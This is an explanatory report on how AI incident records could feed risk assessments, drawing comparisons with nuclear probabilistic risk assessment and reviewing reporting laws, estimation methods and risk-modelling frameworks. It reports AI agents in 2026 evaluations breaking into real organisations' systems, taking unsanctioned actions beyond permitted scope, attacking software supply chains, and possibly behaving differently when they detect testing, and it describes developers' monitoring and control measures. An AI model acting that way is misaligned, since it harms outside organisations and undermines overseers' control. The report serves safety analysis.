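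It is also hard to say how much AI contributed to an incident. Public trackers of software vulnerabilities usually do not record AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. The AIID, by contrast, includes any incident that probably would not have happened without the AI, however much people also contributed. The same attack could therefore be missing from one count of AI incidents and appear in another as though AI had caused it.

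Estimates of the damage vary so much between sources that Jackson and colleagues expect backtesting to be difficult even where records exist. Researchers add to the variation when they fill gaps in the reports. Li and colleagues, for example, assumed the worst when a source did not say clearly whether anybody was harmed. When a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, the researchers treated the decision as a mistake. This is reasonable for sorting incidents into categories, but adding up the harms afterwards would give too high a total.

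One of these problems will probably get worse as attackers come to use AI routinely, and often invisibly. To estimate how much AI adds to the danger of cyberattacks, a modeller needs to know how attackers perform without it, and there will be fewer attacks made without AI to use for comparison. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may eventually have to recruit people and test them with and without AI.

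They also write that PRA suits fields like nuclear power because engineers there can specify and bound the ways a system fails. The missing tsunamis at Fukushima Daiichi and the injection valve that had to reopen show that nuclear engineers can't always do this. Nuclear analysts' real advantage is that when a new failure mode turns up in service, they can often count how many times the equipment worked.

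### Who has to report an AI incident?

As of December 2026, few AI companies are legally required to report incidents to anyone. The table follows Mengesha and colleagues' May review of the laws, except for the postponement in the second row.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | In force in December 2026? | Must anyone publish the reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Yes | No |
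| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Apparently not yet | No |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | From January 2027 | No |

The second row is uncertain because the EU has since amended its law. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect in July 2026 and moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 73 therefore appears not to cover any systems yet.

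Under the EU Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious. Reports under the two articles also go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine them. California's law has an even higher threshold. Jackson and colleagues describe a catastrophic risk under that law as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The hijacked Instagram accounts would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

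US reactor operators have to report much smaller events. Most of their reports do not need analysis as potential precursors, but these reports are still useful because they let analysts see what they have left out. If AI developers report only catastrophes and events close to them, regulators will see few of the smaller failures that might have served as warnings.

The EU also requires some providers to monitor their systems after release, which could in principle produce the missing exposure data. But neither the Act nor its code of practice specifies how providers should analyse the data, so two companies could follow the rules and still produce figures that aren't comparable.

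US securities law reaches more companies, and the reports it requires are public. Companies registered with the SEC must disclose risks, including AI risks, that a reasonable investor would consider important. But these disclosures can be general warnings rather than reports of specific incidents. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, the companies had reported 33, or 1.7 percent. Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

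Coverage depended heavily on who was harmed. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, which can cost the company money directly. For harms to society at large, such as disinformation, the figure was 2 percent. Anyone who used these filings to find gaps in a risk assessment would mostly find risks that worry shareholders.

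### Software in nuclear plants

Nuclear reliability data work best for equipment like pumps and valves. Plants increasingly use digital controls, and the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory whether it could estimate failure rates for those too. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) conclude in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that the laboratory cannot yet do so routinely.

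A search of INPO's database for the years 1997 to 2023 found 636 events that probably involved digital equipment. Hardware played a part in 489 of them and software in 178, with 31 counted under both.

| Type of event | Total | Cause unknown | Share unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 489 | 433 | 89% |
| Software | 178 | 109 | 61% |

Surprisingly, the hardware records are worse than the software records. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps technicians often replace a dead circuit board without finding out why it failed, but have to find a software fault to fix it.

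INPO's records and the licensee event reports also do not consistently state which device failed, how many similar devices the plants have, or how long those had run. The laboratory therefore cannot calculate a failure rate from the 127 central processor failures it knows of, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) has the same problem.

Better records would not solve everything, because software and pumps fail differently. One pump may last years longer than another of the same model, but a program with a wrong setting will fail whenever conditions expose the error, and so will every copy with that setting. One digital fault can also disable several different systems at once, or mislead operators about all of them. Liu and colleagues want analysts to model these links between systems explicitly, since the usual common-cause parameters describe identical components that fail together.

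They also looked for digital faults in the licensee event reports from 2016 to 2023. A keyword search of 1,580 reports produced 206 candidates, and a manual check reduced those to 43. They warn that the search could have missed events described in other words and that some decisions required judgment, but they do not report how often two reviewers agreed. Allmendinger and colleagues were more careful on this point and measured agreement for their AI incidents. On a sample of 100, their main coder, a language model, agreed with a human almost perfectly (a score of 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

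The digital share of licensee event reports rose from 1.4 percent in 2016 to 5.6 percent in 2023. Digital equipment may have become less reliable, or plants may have installed more of it. Nobody can tell which without a count of the devices in service. The AIID's rise from 108 incidents to 148 is ambiguous for the same reason.

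## What can be estimated from a few uneven incident reports?

Public databases of AI incidents lack exposure counts, but some incidents happened in logged tests, where the count is available. An analyst can use ordinary statistics to estimate a rate from those. For incidents in everyday use, the analyst has to assume how many go unreported, and that assumption usually affects the estimate more than the reports do.

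### No events in a known number of runs

Suppose an AI system completes n test runs without an incident. If the true chance of an incident is p per run, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still give a clean record 5 percent of the time is about

3 / n,

which serves as a 95 percent upper limit on the rate. After 300 clean runs the limit is 1 percent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean runs.

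The formula assumes that the runs are independent, that they resemble the use the analyst cares about, and that somebody would have noticed an incident. The last assumption failed at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in July 2026 and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. An analyst who had treated the lack of reports before the search as zero incidents would have calculated an upper limit of 1 in 47,000. The six runs give an observed rate of 1 in 23,500, twice that limit.

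### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in the same month. It ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs (8.2 percent). The Wilson interval, a standard method for binomial data, gives a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.4 percent.

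AISI counted 19 actions, but several actions in one run are not independent events, so the calculation has to use runs. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 must have accounted for nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
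| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The overall rate does not describe any of these models. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, it would have expected about 26 to include unsanctioned action. The other five models had no such runs, but about nine runs each is too few to show that their rates are low. A model with a 28 percent chance of unsanctioned action per run would still get through nine runs without it one time in twenty.

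The runs were not fully independent either. AISI found that later agents used material an earlier one had left online. If the 122 runs were therefore worth only 61 independent ones, the interval for all seven models would widen to about 3.6 to 17.8 percent.

None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions. It also chose a hard task, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. Repeating the exercise many more times would narrow the interval but would not bring the conditions closer to those customers encounter.

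Anthropic's rate is about 1,900 times lower than AISI's, but much of that gap may come from which runs each organization included. All of AISI's agents had internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic does not say how many used the misconfigured machines that made the break-ins possible. If 1,400 did, the rate on those machines would be 0.4 percent. Anthropic also counted only break-ins, while AISI counted failed attempts.

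### When nobody knows how many incidents go unreported

The simplest way to correct for underreporting of incidents in everyday use is to divide the number of reports by the share of incidents that people report. Twelve reports imply 24 incidents if people report half of them and 120 if they report a tenth, but the reports alone cannot show which share is right.

Even a correct average share can mislead if people report some kinds of incident more than others. Say that six of the twelve reports are about serious incidents, which people report half the time, and six are about minor ones, which they report 5 percent of the time. There were then about 12 serious incidents and 120 minor ones, so serious incidents make up half of the reports but only 9 percent of the incidents. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), a study of 14 years of US regulatory data, states that its estimates hold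 only if the unreported cases resemble the reported ones. Where sources disagreed about how many operations surgeons had performed, the study used the highest number, so that any error would make the estimated rate too low. AI researchers can likewise divide an incomplete count of incidents by the highest plausible exposure to get a minimum for the rate.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, without scaling up incident reports. They started with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to the estimated number of US chatbot users, then multiplied by the proportion of undesired responses in OpenAI's own tests, which fell from about 60 percent to 8 percent during 2025.

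| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Scaling up the AI Incident Database's 12 entries for 2025 would have meant multiplying by more than 300,000.

The estimate of four million is probably too high. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, and a model that fails 60 percent of those should do better on typical ones. Mengesha and colleagues also applied OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot. The estimated fall in the harmful share is more reliable than the estimated share itself, because an error that inflates both years' estimates equally cancels out. Even so, when Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they found only a 59 percent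 probability that use had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

They also say that an analyst should publish no estimate if experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. Under that rule, twelve reports are not enough if the reporting share could be anywhere between 0.1 and 50 percent, because the number of incidents could then be anywhere between 24 and 12,000, a factor of 500.

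### Two lists that overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate the reporting share from two lists of incidents. Suppose one list has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 40, or 30 percent. If it also contains 30 percent of all incidents, the total is

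60 × 40 / 12 = 200.

The two lists together contain 88 incidents, so 112 are on neither. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 120 to 265.

The method needs two lists that are compiled independently, and lists drawn from the same press coverage are not. Suppose 400 incidents occurred and journalists covered 200 of them. One database records 60 of the covered incidents and another records 40. If they select independently from the coverage, 12 incidents will appear in both on average, and the formula gives 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. That is the number of incidents that reached the press, and it leaves out the other 200. If the databases' editors also favour the same big stories or copy from each other, the overlap grows and the estimate falls further, to 100 for an overlap of 24.

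The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor have this weakness because both rely on the news. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that such databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

Other problems make the estimate too high. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AIAAIC repository, which had 905 entries in May 2024, with the AI Incident Database, which had 657. AIAAIC also accepts "controversies", which may involve no harm, and the two record different details. Entries outside the shared scope can never match, and an analyst may fail to recognise the same event in two different formats. The estimated total would be about 1,190 if the analyst found 500 matches, but about 1,980 with only 300.

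Duplicate reports have to be removed first. For their question about self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD monitor. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

A better second list would come from a source that does not depend on the press, such as hospital records, insurance claims or a developer's own logs. The records would need enough detail to match individual incidents across the two lists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines news reports with company disclosures and official notices about online content, but those sources count different things, so they can show a trend but not how many incidents appear in more than one source.

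### Adding up near misses

Near misses are much more common than severe accidents. In nuclear power, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, propose a hybrid of accident statistics and PRA. They add up the conditional core damage probabilities of all the precursors on record and divide by the reactor-years:

core damage frequency ≈ (sum of the precursors' probabilities) / (reactor-years).

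Suppose 1,000 reactor-years passed without core damage but produced two precursors that each had a 0.01 probability of leading to it, ten with a probability of 0.001 and thirty with 0.0001. These probabilities add up to 0.033 expected accidents, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Leaving out one of the two worst precursors would lower the result by 30 percent, while leaving out ten of the mildest would lower it by 3 percent.

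The NRC's first precursor study had added up probabilities in the same way, but Wheatley and colleagues want to change the models. The PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events and over 10,000 pages of documentation, and modeling practices differ between countries. Their proposal is to use a few generic models instead, each built from broad functions such as shutting down the reactor and removing its heat. Each precursor would be scored only to the nearest factor of ten, but the same model could be used for incidents at many plants.

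They had not yet built those models, so their first results use existing scores. For US reactors since 1980, they get about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, close to the median of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in recent US PRAs. This is some of the best evidence for the PRAs, since it draws on incidents from thousands of reactor-years.

However, it is not independent evidence, because the precursors' probabilities also come from PRA models, which have the same kinds of gaps. Citing a 2010 NRC paper, Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models did not capture 30 percent of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010. One event can also change an estimate greatly. Their estimate for Japan, South Korea and India is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year without the accidents and near misses of March 2011 at the two Fukushima plants, and nearly ten times higher when these are included.

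An AI version would first need a severe outcome as specific as core damage. "Loss of control" is too vague, because two analysts could disagree about whether it had happened. "An AI agent's malicious code runs on 10,000 computers" would be specific enough. The analysts would then need a defensible probability that each incident could have led to that outcome.

That probability is the hardest part to estimate. In the most serious of AISI's cases, a human reviewer rejected the agent's submission. The incident would score fifty times higher if half of all reviewers would have accepted the submission than if one in a hundred would have. Nuclear analysts can estimate the equivalent figure for a diesel generator from thousands of recorded starts. AI researchers could begin to build such a record by giving reviewers a mixture of sound and malicious submissions and counting the mistakes. They would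 also have to allow for repeated attempts, because an agent that fails with one reviewer can try another.

### Does an old model's incident count for a new one?

What can be estimated depends on what caused the incidents. Anthropic's three incidents all involved test machines that had internet access by mistake. Another model on the same machines would have had the same access, so the incidents are evidence about newer models too until somebody fixes the machines. After that, the old rate no longer applies to any model on them.

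If the cause lay in the model's behaviour, the analyst needs evidence about how the new model behaves, and that evidence can conflict. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But AISI reported in September 2026 that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. An analyst who applied Sol's record to Astra would therefore have overestimated the misbehaviour flagged in OpenAI's tests by a factor of about two and underestimated supply-chain attacks.

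Anthropic's incidents are weak evidence of improvement. Its oldest model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. But the newest model's result comes from a single run, and a model that stops only 5 percent of the time could have produced it. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

An analyst who is unsure can give the old record a partial weight. Suppose an older model had 10 incidents in 100 runs, and the analyst multiplies both numbers by the weight. The table shows the resulting estimates of a newer model's incident rate after a short test and a long one.

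| Weight on the old record | New model: 1 incident in 50 runs | New model: 10 incidents in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 (treat the models as identical) | 7.3% | 3.3% |

The choice of weight changes the estimate by a factor of almost four after the short test, but by much less after the long one. AI developers have an advantage over reactor owners because they can recreate the situation behind an incident and run a new model through it hundreds of times. However, the model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested.

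A common shortcut is to argue that the new system is at least no worse than the old one. US regulators accept a version of this argument for medical devices, and French law requires it for changes to railways. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how little it can justify. If the old system fails with probability p and the assessor has confidence c that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

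1 − c(1 − p).

With p at 0.001 and c at 90 percent, the formula gives about 0.10, a hundred times the old figure. The result is so high because the formula allows for a new system that always fails in the other 10 percent of cases, a possibility that a few successful tests would rule out.

They also show that even an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one can be too optimistic if they start from the old system's estimate and update it with new tests. In an invented example, assessors think the old system is equally likely to be good, failing once in 10,000 uses, or bad, failing once in 10. The new system is just as good if the old one was good, and fails only once in 100 uses if the old one was bad. The new system then passes 100 tests.

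If the assessors use the old system's figures, the tests all but rule out the bad case, since a system that fails once in 10 would almost never pass 100 tests. The expected failure probability drops to about 0.0001. With the correct figures, the bad case is a system that fails once in 100, which would pass all 100 tests 37 percent of the time because the improvement made the remaining fault harder for the tests to reveal. The expected failure probability is then about 0.0028, or 27 times higher.

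Littlewood and colleagues think the same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new setting. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, part of its guidance equipment, in Ariane 5 because they wrongly believed the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. An AI model that moves from a test to a customer's network is in the same position.

### Questions the record cannot answer

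All these methods start from incidents that somebody noticed, so they cannot estimate a kind of harm that never produces a report. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the error. A user who acts on a plausible wrong answer may never connect the result with the chatbot.

Deliberate attacks are almost as difficult to estimate. Attackers do not say how often they try, and their failures rarely become public, so Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Incident records also cannot show whether AI causes more harm than it prevents, because nobody files a report when, for example, a chatbot talks someone out of suicide.

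The reports also cannot show what a model will do in untested conditions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour it saw would be elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real. An agent might behave better in real work if it had thought it was in an exercise, but might not if it had known its actions were real, and the count of 10 in 122 does not distinguish between these cases.

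## Do AI risk assessments and safety cases take account of recorded incidents?

AI risk assessments and safety cases take account of recorded incidents, but less directly than nuclear PRAs do. Researchers who build AI risk models use incidents to suggest scenarios, estimate how much harm attackers do without AI, and check predictions, but they take most of their probabilities from experts. OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026, but its account of the changes gives no estimate of how likely another breach is.

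### Why do AI risk models rely on judgement?

A nuclear analyst can divide a plant into parts such as pumps and valves and look up how often each one fails. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that. They say that, for a traditional risk assessor, modelling a modern AI is like modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They also argue that AI capabilities advance so fast that past failures may not reliably predict future risks.

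Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give a more practical reason in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Reports of AI incidents are too scarce for robust statistics, and a report about an old model may reveal little about how a new one behaves.

These are good reasons not to copy an old failure rate into a new assessment, but weaker reasons to ignore the incident altogether. If an agent once found an unintended route to the internet, analysts know that a test environment can have one, even though the next model may use such a route more or less often. Much of what surrounds a model, including the test machines, monitoring software and staff, also stays the same from one release to the next.

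### A guided search for hazards

Wisakanto's team, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted PRA so that assessors can use it with very few failure statistics. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's characteristics, grouped by what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each characteristic, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed fixed. They consider harm both from a system that does something dangerous well and from one that does its job badly.

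They then write out the steps from the characteristic to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They give each scenario a severity level, from 1 (marginal) to 6 (globally catastrophic), and a likelihood band. The bands are wide because Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. If assessors disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate.

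Assessors using this method can draw on incidents in two places. The most detailed level of the list contains only examples, so assessors have to add their own hazards, and the framework suggests looking for them in collections of documented risks and incidents. Experience with comparable systems can also help assessors calibrate their estimates.

Assessors could have used the search to find the main hazard behind the 2026 breaches, even without an earlier incident to learn from. The heading on access includes "unintended access points", and an assessor who considers the most access an agent could plausibly get will soon think of the open internet. But assessors define the scope before they start. If they limit it to customers' use of a finished product, the assessment will not cover a breach during testing, much as the PRAs for Fukushima Daiichi did not cover tsunamis.

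Assessors have to record the assumptions behind each scenario, so an incident that contradicts one should lead to a revision. The revision may not change the result, however. If a likelihood band runs from 1 to 10 percent, an incident that raised an estimate from 9 to 11 percent would move the scenario up a band. A larger increase, from 2 to 8 percent, would leave it in the same band, so anyone who reads only the bands would miss that change.

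The framework is designed for breadth rather than depth, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a reasonable response to missing scenarios. In 2025 the tool was still an early version, a spreadsheet in its first user tests.

### A historical baseline with an estimate of what AI adds

Murray's team, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, uses incidents more directly. The team first estimates the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. Experts then estimate how much an AI model of a given ability would change each number in that estimate.

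For a cyberattack, the expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability that an attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose 50 groups each attempt a certain kind of attack 4 times a year. Each attempt has three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so 1 percent of attempts succeed. That makes two successful attacks a year, and at $5 million each the baseline is $10 million.

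Experts might judge that with a certain AI model there would be 60 groups making 6 attempts each, and that the steps would succeed with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15. Then 2.7 percent of 360 attempts would succeed, and the expected damage would be about $49 million. (These figures are invented. The real method uses ranges and combines them by simulation.)

Omitted incidents would distort the estimate of damage in dollars more than the estimate of how many times AI multiplies that damage. If the historical sources had missed half the attempts, the true baseline would be $20 million. Experts who scaled up from it in the same proportions would get $97 million with AI, so the damage that AI adds would double from $39 million to $77 million. The ratio between the figures with and without AI would still be 4.9.

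The experts judge what AI adds using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They typically estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if the hardest task its AI could reliably solve were task X. Murray and colleagues list incident reports as another possible source for this step but do not yet use them that way. The background material the experts see includes incident reports and similar past cases, so a recent attack can influence their answers, though nobody could say by how much.

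Omissions are more likely to affect the choice of scenarios. In Murray and colleagues' example, the types of attacker, target and method combine into 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model. They shorten the list partly by favouring combinations that have been common in the past. They also include some new combinations for variety, but an attack missing from the historical sources is less likely to be modelled at all.

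The method also fits the 2026 breaches poorly. Those breaches did not require anyone outside the developers to decide to attack, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is no baseline without AI for accidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

They do say that analysts should review a model if it predicts ten times as much damage as the baseline and the yearly totals show no change. That would catch an estimate that is too high, as long as somebody measures the yearly totals properly. Damage well above the prediction would be an equally good reason for a review. A single incident is weaker evidence, because a model that predicts two successful attacks a year is consistent with one, two or three.

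In a small test of the reviewing process, the team falsified 3 of 12 probabilities and the reasons given for them, then sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three false ones. This shows that one attentive expert can spot a wrong number, but the test did not check whether he would notice a missing scenario, which is harder because the reviewer has no written claim to object to.

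### A network that learns from new evidence

Krystal Jackson, who led the workshop report on AI risk modelling, had earlier worked with another group on a method designed to be updated with new evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as a model's autonomy or the quality of the malware it writes, with arrows showing how they influence one another. Each variable has a probability for each of its possible states. When analysts enter new evidence about one variable, software recalculates the probabilities of the others.

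The calculation also works backwards, from an incident to its likely causes. Suppose analysts want to know how readily a type of agent will use an unintended route to the internet. They think there is a 90 percent chance that it seldom does so (in 1 run out of 100 in which a route is open) and a 10 percent chance that it often does (in 1 out of 2). Their starting estimate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

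An agent then has one run with an open route and uses it. The probability that this type of agent often does so becomes

(0.1 × 0.5) / 0.059 ≈ 0.85,

and the estimate for the next such run rises to about 0.43. But if the route had been open in 100 runs and the agent had used it in only one of them, the "often" theory would be all but impossible. The estimate would fall to 0.01, below where it started. The network needs the uneventful runs as much as the incident.

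Where data are scarce, the proposal uses expert estimates, weighted by each expert's confidence. The weight works like the prior in a nuclear PRA, so an incident can leave a very confident expert's estimate almost unchanged. That confidence may not be justified in a field this new.

Analysts can also use new incidents to test the whole network, by entering only what they could have known beforehand and checking whether the network predicted the event. The paper suggests two recent cyberattack campaigns, "vibe hacking" and GTG-1002, as examples. A single event is a weak test of a probability, but it can help analysts choose between two networks. If one network had given the event a 10 percent chance and the other a 1 percent chance, the event would favour the first by a factor of ten.

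If the network has no variable for unintended internet access, analysts can't enter a breach of that kind without redrawing the diagram. The paper acknowledges this and calls for regular reviews of the network's structure as well as its numbers. It also warns that many networks allow only success or failure at each step, so they can leave out partial successes, including many near misses.

### What would make analysts revise the model?

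| | Guided search | Baseline plus uplift | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where incidents enter | Ideas for hazards; calibration | Historical baseline; choice of scenarios; background for experts | Probabilities; tests of the network |
| Main source of the estimates | Assessors' judgement, in bands | Historical data, then experts | Experts, updated with data |
| What should prompt a revision | An incident contradicts a recorded assumption | Actual harm differs clearly from the prediction | New evidence changes the numbers; a failed prediction or missing variable changes the structure |
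| What can hide an incident | A wide band or a narrow scope | A scenario that nobody chose | A very confident expert |

None of the three has a rule as definite as the NRC's threshold for a precursor. In the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, experts generally agreed that evidence should trigger updates and that a fixed schedule is not enough. Good reasons to update would include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result, or the failure of an important assumption. The experts did not agree on how often to update, and several feared that the field has too few people and too little money to keep its risk models current.

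To make such updates practical, participants suggested keeping a list of every assumption with its evidence and a confidence level. When somebody reports an incident, the modellers could search the list for assumptions it contradicts. Nuclear analysts could have used such a list at Big Rock Point, where a severed pipe contradicted the assumption that routine tests would reveal a broken shutdown system.

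The experts also thought that many current methods give a lower limit on the risk, because each covers only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower limit can help a company decide which safeguard to build first, but a claim that a system is safe needs an upper limit.

### What did developers change in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

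OpenAI's published rules from before July were mostly about models in use. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies risk assessment to released models and "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around human oversight. It is unclear whether that would include a breach of another company during a test. But the document was not meant to be complete. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said that a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the basis for managing the most serious risks.

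OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that date. The breach was one of two reasons, and the other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level of cyber capability in OpenAI's policy.

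OpenAI admits in the post that it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It is sensible to concentrate on the biggest risks, as nuclear PRA analysts also do. But a ranking of risks can be wrong, and monitoring that follows the ranking will collect little evidence to correct it.

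For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. If those systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

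The company also separated risky work from the internet more strictly, so that an agent should not be able to escape through a single compromised component. This resembles the single-failure approach of conventional nuclear safety analysis, which does not consider failures that occur together.

In a post, OpenAI describes monitoring, alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another. If each missed a dangerous action one time in ten, and they failed independently, all three would miss it one time in 1,000. But OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, and models with similar training might share a blind spot. If a shared fault defeated all three safeguards even 1 percent of the time, all three would miss about 11 dangerous actions in 1,000. The post gives no failure rate for any of the safeguards, so outsiders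 can't do this calculation with real numbers.

OpenAI had learned from a different set of failures a few weeks earlier. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which the company had tried out among its own staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew it, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. Because models forgot their instructions during long tasks, the company trained them to remember. OpenAI reports that models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use.

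This is close to what the NRC's advisers wanted from operating experience in 1978. An incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's assessment, and the company added something to fill it. However, the evidence comes only from OpenAI. A test built from an old failure is also best at detecting that same failure, and the long-task model had presumably passed tests built from what OpenAI knew at the time.

Over the same period, Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" in its July system card for Claude Opus 5 to "low" in its September card for Opus 5.5. The breaches did not necessarily cause this change, since the two cards cover different models.

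### Thresholds without frequencies

Risk ratings such as "low" are hard to update. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* reviews the levels of cyber capability at which developers promise extra safeguards, and finds that most rely on terms such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to an attacker and have no probabilities attached. Some contain numbers. For example, the AI company Magic uses a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, and xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These numbers describe what a model can do or how bad the result would be, but do not include how often it would happen.

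An incident can still affect whether a model is judged to have crossed such a threshold, by showing that the model is more capable than its developer thought. But it can't raise the estimated frequency of incidents, because nobody has estimated one. If a model had already crossed the threshold, ten more breaches wouldn't change its classification.

The paper also criticises developers for comparing each new model to existing AI systems rather than to a world without them. Suppose a company accepts any model that is no more than 20 percent riskier than the last. After five releases, the risk could be about 2.5 times the original, even though every model met the company's standard. NASA's managers came to accept foam damage in a similar way.

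### Indicators that can contradict a claim

Engineers of automated vehicles have a more systematic way to connect incidents to a safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for these vehicles, uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its limit, the company has to treat the claim as doubtful, even if nobody has been hurt.

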